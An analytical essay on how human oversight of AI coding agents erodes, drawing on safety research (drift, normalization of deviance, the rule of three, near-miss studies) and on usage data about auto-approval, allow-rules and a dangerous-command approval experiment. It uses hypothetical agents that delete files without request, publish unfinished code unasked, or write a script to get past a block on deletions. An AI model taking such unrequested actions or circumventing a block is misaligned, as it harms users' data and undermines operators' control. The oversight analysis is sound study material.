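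Lastly, the regulators and committees that should protect an organization can drift with it. They depend on the same incomplete information as the company, and their approval makes a looser practice official. Dekker observes that before 1985, somebody might have reported a missed end play check at 2,500 hours (the NTSB's figures suggest 5,000) as an incident. By 1996 the FAA had agreed to let the airline go far longer between checks, so going past the old limit was no longer an incident to report.

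### Pressure toward a boundary nobody can see

Dekker built on the work of the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, whose *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) pictures daily work as movement inside a space with three boundaries. Crossing the first means bankruptcy, crossing the second means more work than people can bear, and crossing the third can mean an accident. Managers push for efficiency to avoid bankruptcy, and workers look for easier methods to avoid overload. People also constantly vary their methods to suit local conditions, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of molecules in a gas. The pressures to reduce cost and effort turn this variation into a steady migration toward the accident boundary.

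People can't easily see the accident boundary because a well-designed system has several layers of protection. If someone skips one layer, the others usually hold and nothing visible happens. Whether a shortcut is safe depends on which shortcuts people elsewhere have taken. Rasmussen traces this pattern in the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge, Belgium. The people in charge of harbor design, cargo, passengers and schedules had each tried to save money or time, and none of them could see the combined effect on the ship.

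Suppose a developer stops reading a coding agent's diffs because tests and backups have caught every mistake for months. A colleague in another department then turns off the nightly backup to save money on storage. Each decision looks reasonable as long as the other safeguard is in place. The agent's results look the same the next morning, so neither person learns that the safety margin is gone.

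Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* studies a 1994 accident in which two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. Almost two years of investigations identified no single culprit. Snook attributes the accident to "practical drift", the slow separation of what people do from what the written procedure requires. The Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *The Anatomy of Drift* adds that such local adaptations become dangerous when nobody reports them to central planners, who keep planning as if people followed the procedure.

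Alaska Airlines lengthened the maintenance intervals in its manual, so an auditor who compared the airline's schedule with the manual would have found that they agreed. Operators of AI agents can also drift by changing their rules, or they can stop following them. One team might require a person to review every change, then stop doing the reviews without changing the policy. Another might rewrite the policy whenever review becomes inconvenient, so that its records show perfect compliance. An auditor could find the first team's drift by comparing its practice with its current rules, but would need older versions of the policy to find the second team's.

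### Drift without a warning sign

Dekker treats Vaughan's normalization of deviance as one part of drift. Vaughan explains how a group that sees a signal of danger comes to interpret it as acceptable. Dekker focuses more on how a whole system of manufacturers, operators and regulators drifts toward failure, sometimes without any signal that anyone could have read.

Alaska Airlines mechanics didn't have to record their end play measurements, and the manufacturer had shown no interest in collecting them, so nobody could follow the wear from one check to the next. The mechanics also had to grease the jackscrew through two openings barely big enough for a hand, sometimes outdoors at night. The man who did the last lubrication had started wearing a head lamp. Dekker asks why anyone would have reported these conditions when they were part of the job. He concludes that normal work, rather than a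 series of incidents, precedes accidents in very safe industries, so he doubts that better incident reporting would prevent them.

Dekker's own example contains more signals than this conclusion suggests. Douglas, the original manufacturer, had expected an end play of 0.0265 inch at the end of a jackscrew's life. After the reports of fast wear, it introduced the end play check in 1967 and raised the permitted maximum to 0.040 inch. Douglas did more than tolerate the problem, since it also hardened the screw, but raising the limit after finding unexpected wear fits the pattern Vaughan described. The reading of exactly 0.040 inch in 1997 was another signal. Vaughan's account fits these two moments better than Dekker's, but Dekker's better explains how the airline could go so long without checking again.

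The interval extensions wouldn't count as normalization under the four conditions, because nobody saw a departure from the standard and excused it. The airline and the FAA changed the standard first, and the airline then worked to the new one. Similarly, an operator might give an AI agent write access to a live database because a task needs it. Granting that access isn't an anomaly, so somebody searching the agent's logs for misbehavior won't find it. If the agent later deletes the wrong table, the access will have mattered more than any odd action in the logs.

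### Workarounds that hide the trouble

In 2000 Dekker and David Woods, who studies how people work with machines, described what they called a pattern of reverberations, which often follows when an opaque new technology arrives in a demanding workplace. As Woods (2002) summarizes it in *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice*, the technology brings new capabilities, which raise demands and create new complications. People devise workarounds to get the work done. The designers intended neither the complications nor the workarounds. Because the workarounds are incomplete or brittle, a failure occasionally gets past them. Reviewers then blame human error, because the workarounds had hidden the complications from them and from the designers.

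Demands rise because of what Woods calls the law of stretched systems, which holds that organizations use any improvement to get more work done, faster. If an agent halves the time a programmer needs for a task, her manager may soon expect twice as many tasks, and she loses the time she could have spent checking the agent's work.

*Common reverberations of introducing AI* (Allspaw, 2026) applies the sequence to software teams. When AI generates the code, a developer becomes a reviewer of work she didn't write and can't easily question. She develops her own rules, such as never letting the agent change the login system, and adds them to her personal instructions for it. The company doesn't know about these rules. It sees more code arriving and comes to expect that amount, so her reviews get shallower. When a flaw gets past her review, people removed from the work say she should have caught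 it.

His second case is an agent that helps engineers diagnose outages. Experienced engineers learn to cross-check its answers, but newcomers who have always had the agent never learn enough to do so. One day the agent leaves a critical signal out of a summary, and an engineer applies the wrong fix. The third case, about AI-drafted messages to customers, comes closest to the process discussed here. After a run of drafts without major problems, the staff edit more lightly and shorten their checklists, until a message goes out with a promise the company can't keep.

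Allspaw says he constructed these cases to see whether plausible ones could fit the pattern, so they show how the mechanism might work but not how often it does. Still, the coding case points to something Vaughan's account could easily miss. Suppose an agent publishes unfinished code without being asked, nothing breaks, and the developer adds a line to the agent's instructions forbidding it. She hasn't accepted the behavior, and her standard is now stricter. But her colleagues never hear about the event, and her manager thinks the agent works well enough to deserve wider access.

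### Is drift visible only in hindsight?

Critics object that anyone who knows the outcome can find drift in the events that led to it. *Fallibility realised is not drift into failure*, a blog post about a study of the 2010 Pike River coal mine disaster, criticizes the study for using Dekker's idea uncritically and making the event fit it. Dekker calls the slide into disaster "easy to see and depict in retrospect". He has also written that all open systems are "continually adrift" inside their safety limits. If so, finding drift before an accident tells us very little, because we would also have found it in organizations that never had one. The FAA notes that airlines normally adjusted their maintenance intervals to suit their operations and that Alaska's extensions were not considered unusual. Most such changes presumably did not lead to accidents.

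Some kinds of drift can be measured before anything fails. Alaska Airlines' maintenance intervals were on paper, and anyone with access could have plotted them in 1996. According to the NTSB, Alaska had the second-longest end play interval among all operators of this family of airplanes, and its interval exceeded the manufacturer's limit in flight hours by about a third. After the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to inspect their jackscrews. AVM Magazine reports that the inspections found two more airplanes with severely worn nuts, both from Alaska. Two airplanes are a small sample, and the inspectors looked only after the accident, but this comparison between airlines is much better evidence than a persuasive story about a single airplane.

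The lubrication interval supports the reply less well. At about 2,550 hours, it was well within the manufacturer's recommendation of 3,600, so an auditor would probably have approved it. Someone who checked older documents could have shown that the margin was shrinking, but not how much was left. People can therefore measure a system's drift without knowing when it will fail. To test whether the drift matters, researchers would have to choose the measure and starting point in advance, follow organizations that tighten their checks as well as those that loosen them, and count the ones that don't fail. Dekker's five features don't provide such a test because he doesn't quantify them.

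### What to measure for AI agents

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) looks for similar weaknesses in a hypothetical AI company that uses coding agents internally. The researchers reconstructed the company's controls from public documents, such as developers' safety frameworks. The documents describe a list of commands that an agent may run without human approval, but they don't identify who maintains the list. Code reviewers judge one change at a time, so nobody has the task of noticing when many acceptable changes together loosen the controls. The researchers also found a named authority that could expand an agent's deployment but none that could reduce it. They caution that companies may have unpublished internal arrangements.

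Permissions are the easiest thing to count. An operator can record how many commands run without a permission prompt, which files and databases the agent can change, and how many sessions use auto-approve. The record should also include withdrawn permissions. Forty new permissions in a year with no withdrawals would suggest that access only grows, even if each request was sensible.

Dropped checks are harder to count because a check can stay on the calendar while covering less and less. Alaska's switch from flight hours to months had this effect, since its airplanes were flying more hours each month. If a team reads its agents' logs every Friday and the agents start doing ten times as much work, each review has to cover ten times as many actions, though the team may think its supervision hasn't changed. A better measure is the share of an agent's actions or code changes that a person examined,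 and how long the person spent on them.

The third measure is the number of exceptions that became permanent. For example, a developer gives an agent administrator rights for a weekend to move some data, and the agent still has them months later. If every exception has an expiry date, the operator can count how many stayed in force past that date, how many were renewed, and how many became default settings for new projects.

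All three counts need a fixed starting point, such as the settings when the team first deployed the agent. A rise doesn't prove drift, because a newer model may be more reliable or a better sandbox may contain its mistakes. Whoever loosens a check should have technical evidence that the change creates no hazard, as the NTSB demanded for critical aircraft parts. For an agent, that evidence might be a successful restore from backup or a test in which it had the new access and an opportunity to misuse it, but a month without complaints would not be enough.

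## How much does a run of harmless anomalies prove?

A month without complaints is weak evidence that an agent's odd behavior is safe, but statistics can measure how strong that evidence is. Surgeons face the same problem when every patient so far has come through a new operation well. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand's 1983 article "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" offered doctors a shortcut for such cases. Statisticians call it the rule of three.

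### The rule of three

Suppose an agent has made n unrequested deletions, and none of them caused a loss. If each deletion independently has the same probability p of causing a loss, the probability that all n are harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ.

A high p would make a long clean run surprising. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5 percent, so the largest p that is still plausible solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

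Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So np is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

If n cases have passed without harm, 3/n approximates the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval for the risk of harm. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this formula for more than 30 cases and urges surgeons to remember it when a journal reports a complication rate of zero. At 30 cases, the formula gives 10 percent, and the exact answer is 9.5 percent.

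After 300 harmless deletions, the upper bound on the loss rate is 1 percent. An agent that makes 50 unrequested deletions a week reaches 300 in six weeks. At a loss rate of 1 percent, 26 of the 2,600 deletions it makes in a year would destroy something that mattered. Six clean weeks are therefore compatible with a loss every other week. To lower the bound to one loss a year, the team would need 7,800 clean deletions in a row, which would take three years.

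The 1 percent figure is only the highest rate that the record hasn't made implausible. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, so the figure doesn't predict 26 losses. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticizes the rule as pessimistic, and more so when someone combines several risks. If the 300 deletions were divided evenly among ten types of file, each type would have 30 cases and a bound of 10 percent. A team that applied that bound to every type would prepare for 260 losses a year. But if the true rate were 10 percent for all ten types, the chance of 300 clean deletions would be about 1 in 50 trillion.

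The bound also doesn't measure the size of a loss. A 1 percent risk is tolerable when it means losing ten minutes' work, but not when it means losing the customer database.

### Comparing possible loss rates

The rule of three doesn't distinguish between rates below the bound, but the differences between them can matter a great deal. The table shows how likely 300 clean deletions would be at four possible loss rates, and how many losses to expect at each rate in a year of 2,600 deletions.

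| True loss rate | Chance of 300 clean deletions | Expected losses in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 26 |
| 1 in 300 | 37% | 8.7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 2.6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 0.26 |

The team loses something every four or five months at a rate of 1 in 1,000, and about once in four years at 1 in 10,000. The clean record barely helps to tell these rates apart, because it is only about 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate (0.97 versus 0.74). Someone who considered the two rates equally likely beforehand should now give the lower one a probability of 57 percent. The team would need about 3,300 clean deletions, or 15 months' worth, to favor the lower rate by a factor of 20.

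The same record is much better evidence against a very dangerous agent. It is 15 times as likely at a rate of 1 in 1,000 as at 1 in 100. After six good weeks, an operator can therefore mostly rule out the worst rates, but can't conclude that the agent is extremely safe.

The record can't show which low rate is correct, so the answer depends heavily on what the team knew beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends including that knowledge in the calculation as an informative prior, an explicit estimate of how likely each rate was before the data came in. Suppose one team's agent deletes files that the software rebuilds every night, and another's deletes scanned contracts. After 300 clean cases each, the two teams should still reach different conclusions. The paper also cautions that using the 95 percent bound to be conservative may lead to worse decisions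 later. A team that planned for 26 losses a year might move someone from checking the code that handles payments to approving every deletion.

### When old cases stop counting

All of this arithmetic assumes that the next deletion resembles the last 300. A new model breaks that assumption, because its developer may have trained it to finish more of a job on its own. Some of the old record may still apply if the two models behave alike, but the team can't know that until it compares them on the same tasks.

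New permissions also limit what a run of harmless anomalies can prove. If the agent could reach only one project folder and can now reach the company's shared drive, its old deletions are no evidence of what it does there. Twenty-four shuttle missions had returned safely before *Challenger*'s last launch. Even if every launch had carried the same risk, that record would have been compatible with a loss rate of up to 12 percent, and no earlier flight had a joint temperature close to 31°F.

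Teams can also easily overcount harmless cases. If an agent deletes 300 files with one command, that counts as one case. If it deletes them over ten runs of the same nightly cleanup, the count is closer to ten cases than to 300. By the exact formula, ten cases without a loss are compatible with a loss rate of up to 26 percent. Some harm also surfaces late. If the accountants open a folder once a quarter, the team can't yet call last month's deletions there harmless.

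Records of harmless anomalies are most misleading when a safeguard prevented the harm. Suppose version control covered all 300 deletions, and the team used it twelve times to restore files it needed. Nothing was lost, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 percent on the rate of loss for deletions under version control. But the agent deleted something necessary in 4 percent of cases. In a folder without version control, at 50 deletions a week, that would mean about two losses every week. A team that records only losses will leave out the twelve restorations, which are the most useful entries in the log. Feynman made a similar complaint about NASA, where officials had counted a partly burned O-ring that held as evidence of a safety margin.

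### How people react to near misses

If a team had no idea how often its agent deleted something important, twelve deleted folders should worry it, even though all of them were restored. Experiments suggest that people often find such events reassuring instead.

In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager. The manager's mission succeeded in one version of the story, failed in another, and escaped failure by chance in a third. Participants rated the lucky manager about the same as the successful one, and rated only the manager whose mission failed lower. This is outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result even when the result depended on luck. Dillon and Tinsley consider it a missed chance to learn, since nobody asks a manager to account for a mission that went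 well.

In a second set of studies, participants who knew about earlier near misses chose a riskier option than participants who didn't. One could defend their choice as learning from the data. Each time a hazard passes without damage, it becomes slightly more likely that the hazard is mild, and a person who updates their estimate accordingly (Bayesian updating) is reasoning correctly.

Dillon and Tinsley concluded that near misses lowered people's sense of danger without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. If that is right, an operator might know that 300 deletions without a loss are compatible with a loss rate of 1 percent and still feel safe enough to stop checking. Teaching people the rule of three would then help less than one might hope.

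A near miss can make people more or less careful, depending on how they interpret it. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes the abstract of a 2012 study by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin. The study found that people underestimated later dangers and took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls this a "resilient" near miss, because the escape makes the system seem able to cope. A near miss is "vulnerable" when people see it as a disaster that almost happened, which makes them more likely to take precautions. One of her examples is a house that survives a mudslide because of where some trees happened to grow. The owner can conclude that the house is safe there, or that only the trees saved it.

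Two people can write accurate reports of the same deletion that give opposite impressions. "Agent removed templates, restored in two minutes, no data lost" suggests resilience, while "Agent removed the only working copy of the templates, and version control happened to cover that folder" suggests vulnerability. The reader's temperament probably matters too. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a questionnaire, developed with 298 online respondents, that measures a person's general tendency to see near misses as signs of resilience or vulnerability.

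### Do the findings hold up?

Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin found a similar effect for floods and hurricanes. According to Newswise's *disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, both professional risk experts and members of the public took fewer precautions after a near miss. This extends the result to new hazards and to people with relevant expertise, but it isn't an independent replication, because Dillon and Tinsley also ran the original experiments.

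Some support comes from a study of how Californians responded to aftershock warnings after the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake, reviewed in *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness*. Residents who had suffered little damage in the first shock tended to expect little from later ones too, which the researchers called normalization bias. The study looked at people facing a real hazard, but no one controlled where the earthquake struck or how badly, so the comparison is less clean than an experiment.

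Other field studies found contrary evidence. Dillon describes research by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter on two hurricanes in 1996. Many people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. Dow and Cutter expected that this false alarm might make people ignore the next warning, but it played only a minor role in their decisions when Hurricane Fran approached. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter*, a survey of agricultural students in Ireland, found that the 106 students who had had a close call on a farm in the past year perceived more risk than their classmates. Depending on the type of risk, between 78 and 91 percent of them fell into the higher risk-perception category.

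The Irish result doesn't refute the experiments. Most of these close calls were probably of the vulnerable kind, since somebody who has just missed being crushed by a bull is unlikely to conclude that the farm is resilient. The survey also can't show whether the close calls or the worry came first, because students who already worried about accidents may have noticed and remembered more close calls. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that near misses make people careless in general. An AI agent's near misses seem more likely to reassure the operator, since they usually appear as a line in a log, often after somebody has fixed the problem. This is a guess from the pattern of results, because the studies were about spacecraft, storms, earthquakes and farms.

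### Learning about rare events from experience

People also underestimate dangers they have never seen come close to happening. For *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students at the Technion a series of choices between two options with different payoffs. Half the students read the odds on a screen. The others saw two buttons and no odds. Each click drew a sample result from that button's option, and they could click as often as they liked before making one choice for real money.

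One problem resembles an operator's decision about whether to keep checking an agent. The students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10 percent chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average, at 3.2 points. The gamble attracted 36 percent of the students who had read the odds and 72 percent of those who had learned by clicking. Across all six problems in the experiment, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction expected if people who learn from experience give rare events too little weight.

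This is partly because the students stopped early. They clicked a median of 15 times per problem, or about seven times per button, and 78 percent of them saw the rare event less often than its true probability would predict. This happens in small samples even when people have no bias. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times and an event has a 10 percent chance on every draw, the average person will see it twice, but 392 will see it once or never and only 323 will see it more than twice. The students' samples strongly affected their choices. When the rare event was a bad one that had come up less often than expected, 92 percent chose the option that could produce it, compared with 50 percent when it had come up at least as often as expected.

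Hertwig and colleagues counted any event with a probability of 20 percent or less as rare. Serious losses from an agent are presumably much rarer than that, which makes the sampling problem worse. If 1 in 1,000 deletions caused a serious loss and 100 teams each watched 300 deletions, about 74 teams would see no loss. Those teams would have read their logs correctly and would still have reason to think their agent safer than it is.

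Researchers have disagreed about whether small samples fully explain why people underweight rare events. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar proposed in 2006 that they do, which would mean that people weigh what they have seen quite sensibly but have seen too little. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that underweighting goes beyond sampling error. If small samples are the only cause, a company could correct the problem by pooling the logs of all its teams, but pooling would correct only part of it if people also underweight rare events that they have seen at their true frequency.

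*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, by Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, is the largest test so far, combining more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. It found a robust gap between the choices of people who read the odds and those of people who learned from experience, although the gap varied with the structure of the problem. Small samples were the biggest cause, but a gap remained when sampling error was almost gone. There were also signs that the two groups weighed probabilities differently when one option was risky and the other safe, which is roughly the choice an operator faces when deciding whether to review a change. This evidence is considerably stronger than the evidence on near misses, but it comes from small bets in a laboratory.

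### The case for relaxing a rule

Many rules for agents should be relaxed. A team often writes its rules before it has seen the agent work, so it sensibly makes them strict. It may then find that the agent keeps deleting temporary files that the software regenerates. Stopping the agent each time takes up people's attention and protects nothing. If every change to the original rules counted as deviance, the team could never correct a rule it got wrong.

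Near misses raise the same problem of hindsight that critics see in Dekker's account of drift. When a storage tank explodes, investigators almost always find earlier near misses, but Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, asks whether that tank had more of them than tanks that didn't explode. Similarly, if an agent destroys a database and its logs show strange deletions, the question is whether it made more of them than agents that did no such damage. Sandman still thinks people may well dismiss near misses as false alarms when nothing has gone wrong, rather than overreact to them.

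The experiments on outcome bias are open to a related objection. In a written scenario, participants can know that luck saved the mission, so the good result should not improve their opinion of the manager. Operators rarely know whether luck prevented harm, so when an agent reorganizes a folder and everything still works, the result is some evidence that the agent understood what the files were for. After a near miss, a successful restore shows that the backup works, but the agent should not get credit for that.

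Sometimes a clean record is enough by itself. If recovering from a loss would take ten minutes, and the model, permissions and type of task have stayed the same through thousands of harmless deletions, the team can stop worrying without investigating further. This would still be normalization of deviance by the four conditions, since the team would have accepted the behavior because no harm followed, but it would be a sensible decision. The same reasoning is risky when the record is short, conditions have changed or a loss would be severe.

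### Learning or normalization?

For any anomaly whose effects could have taken more than ten minutes to fix, the main difference between learning from it and normalizing it is whether somebody found out why it did no harm. The agent's reasons may be hard to recover, but a person can inspect the files, backups and permissions to find out why nothing broke.

Suppose two teams have the same record of 300 deletions and twelve restorations. On the first team, a developer spends an afternoon looking at what the agent deleted. She finds that 288 of the deletions removed temporary files and that the other twelve removed files that version control had saved. The team then lets the agent delete temporary files in one named folder and requires it to ask before deleting anything elsewhere. The second team agrees that the deletions have never been a problem and stops mentioning them.

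The first team's explanation predicts where a deletion would do damage, so the team can test it. It could give the agent a copy of the project with version control turned off and add some files that look unused but aren't. The second team's conclusion, "never a problem", gives it nothing to test and would apply equally to a folder of temporary files and a folder of contracts.

An explanation isn't enough if nobody checks it. NASA kept relying on its explanation of O-ring erosion even after the erosion of a nozzle ring had far exceeded the predicted maximum. An explanation also stops being valid when the facts behind it change. If the developer's finding that the behavior is harmless depends on version control, permission for the behavior should end when somebody moves the project to a drive without it.

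Whether a team's rules get tighter or looser over time is evidence of how seriously it investigates anomalies. A team that really investigates them will sometimes discover that it was lucky and tighten a rule. If every investigation in a year has ended with the agent getting more freedom, the agent may be unusually well behaved, but more likely the team decided first and looked for reasons afterwards.

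Knowing why one anomaly was harmless doesn't show that the next one will be. Suppose an agent is blocked from deleting files and writes a script to get around the block, and a developer finds that the script removed only temporary files. That fully explains why nobody lost anything, but the next block the agent gets around may be protecting something else. Before the team relaxes its rule on workarounds, it also has to find out what else the agent will do to get past a block.

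## Do operators check less when nothing goes wrong?

An operator whose agent has done no harm for months might check it less, and usage records are one way to find out whether this happens. Some of the most detailed records come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed how people used Claude Code from late 2025 to early 2026, when it showed a permission prompt before each action by default. To protect users' privacy, the researchers counted settings and interruptions and had Claude classify the rest, instead of reading the sessions themselves.

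### Auto-approval and interruptions

The researchers compared sessions by user experience among people who had signed up after September 19, 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40 percent. Interruptions also rose, from 5 percent of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9 percent among more experienced users. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

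Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent rather than neglect. New users approve every step, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If that is right, the interruptions show "some form of active monitoring", and a higher auto-approve rate doesn't mean people check less.

That may well be true of many users, but the figures don't establish it. To reach 750 sessions in the five months between sign-up and publication, someone had to run about five a day. Every regular user passes through the first 50 sessions, but only the heaviest users reach 750, and they may have preferred auto-approve from the beginning. Average auto-approve use would then rise with experience even if no individual had changed. Anthropic mentions two other explanations. New users start with the default setting and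 may need time to change it, and experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

Interruptions per turn are also an awkward measure of attention, because a turn can contain one action or a hundred. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that each message from a novice at the task set off about 5 actions, and each message from an expert about 12. If new and experienced users differed by as much, new users' 5 interruptions per 100 turns would equal 1 per 100 actions, and experienced users' 9 per 100 turns would equal 0.75. Experienced users would then interrupt more turns but let more actions pass between interruptions. This is only an illustration, since knowing a subject well is different from having used Claude Code for months.

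People interrupt for many reasons, too. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32 percent corrected Claude or gave it missing technical context. Another 17 percent came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 percent when users already had enough help to continue on their own. Of the common reasons Anthropic lists, only the first two could plausibly include many reactions to an unwanted action.

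Between August and December 2025, the company's own staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Intervening less is sensible when the agent needs less help. A team that had stopped checking the agent's work would also intervene less, though its results probably wouldn't improve as much.

### What the permission figures show

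Six months later, Anthropic described its users' habits much less favorably in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many click through by reflex. The article announces that an automated check will replace most prompts by default on several subscription plans, so the company had an interest in showing that people review badly.

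A high approval rate is weak evidence of inattention. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, someone who read every prompt carefully could still approve 99.9 percent of them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier approval rate of 93 percent for Claude Code. A rise from 93 to 97 percent could reflect growing inattention, but it could also reflect a better agent or a change in which actions trigger a prompt.

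Claude can present a plan for approval before it starts work, and users reject 39 percent of these plans, so they are willing to say no when a decision seems worth their time. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes developers who put most of their effort into the plan so that they will have less to supervise later. This is a sensible way to divide their attention, but it gives little protection against anomalies, because an agent can still delete something that wasn't in the plan.

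Settings files are a more lasting record of what people have accepted. They can contain allow-rules, which let matching commands run without a prompt. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Five percent allowed every shell command, and another 43 percent allowed any command that starts a language interpreter such as Python, which in practice gives the agent nearly the same freedom. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25 percent of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

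*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that always-allow settings "silently widen the trusted surface". Someone who clicks "don't ask again" on a harmless command also approves later, unseen commands. This makes acceptance a standing rule, which meets the fourth condition for normalization. But the user was usually accepting an ordinary command, not an anomaly, so the growth of allow-rules fits Dekker's account of drift better than Vaughan's account of normalization.

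Operators also check less simply because approval prompts are tiresome and often uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents causing trouble with files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on auto-approval, which some people do to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever the script contains. A user who reads that prompt carefully and approves it hasn't accepted a departure from the standard, because the prompt didn't show one.

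### One dangerous command among many safe ones

Approval rates are more informative when researchers know which prompts should be refused. Anthropic set up an experiment with such a prompt, hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

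Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6 percent) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The company's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused 6 of the commands that the check let through, and the other 110 got past both.

The share of testers who did not approve the dangerous command fell from about 17 percent to 5 percent after they had answered dozens of prompts without any bad result. This is the best evidence so far that people check less when nothing goes wrong. But most of the inattention was there early on, when about 83 percent of testers approved the command. The run of harmless prompts can account for at most the later rise of 12 percentage points in approvals.

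Even those 12 points are uncertain. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people at different stages. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose the moment for the swap or how many testers had already answered 50 prompts. If the testers who answered that many worked faster or less carefully than the rest, part of the decline would come from that difference between testers.

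The testers also had no stake in the code. A developer whose own database is at risk has much more reason to read the prompt, so the overall rate of 13.6 percent may be too pessimistic. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. The company also designed the prompts that it compared with its new check, and people might have caught more if the prompts had explained each command's effect. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that constant confirmation doesn't lead to safe behavior, but points out that the automated check still misses 11 percent of the commands.

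Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3 percent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. This supports the experiment's result, but users chose their own mode and may have given the agent different work in each, which could account for some of the difference.

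The experiment measured alert fatigue rather than normalization, because the earlier prompts were for routine commands. An experiment on normalization would have to show people a series of small, visible oversteps that did no harm, and then a larger one.

### Do people watch instead of approving?

If experienced users have moved from approving steps to monitoring, they should be watching their agents in other ways. Researchers have asked developers about this and received mixed answers.

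For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers rarely watched an agent while it ran, and most never looked at its reasoning unprompted. They preferred to give it small tasks and review the results, and one read and approved every line. Many also treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done. That habit would hide anomalies such as unrequested actions, which a plan doesn't list.

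Surveys from 2026 found more monitoring. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September, and 57 percent said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69 percent of the 107 people who answered the questions on permissions said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary, but 40 percent said they let agents run with little active monitoring. Respondents could choose both answers, and many people presumably do both, depending on the task. Agents also worked for longer stretches by 2026, which gave people more time to watch. But all these figures are self-reported, and people may overstate how closely they look.

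Other answers from the 203 developers are hard to reconcile with a simple shift to monitoring. Wu and colleagues found that 64 percent often approved at least one of seven types of agent action without close review. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61 percent, not significantly lower than among the others. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to approve actions less carefully and were no more likely to use other safeguards. Only 20 percent logged or audited what their agents did. A developer who reads every line of a diff can still miss a deleted file or a borrowed password, because neither has to appear in the code.

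Hearing about problems with agents didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers were surveyed only once, so the results can't show whether the knowledge or the habit came first. Some of these approvals were probably reasonable, since familiar, low-risk actions don't need close review.

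Salerno and colleagues came closest to asking people directly whether they check less when nothing goes wrong. About 34 percent of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 32 percent said they stepped back after an agent had proved reliable. In one of the 18 interviews before the survey, a practitioner recalled worrying about permissions at first, then noticing that "it's asking for similar permissions. So after that, I stopped caring". The researchers suspect the true share is higher than people admit. Still, two-thirds reported no such change, and another interviewee had become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents.

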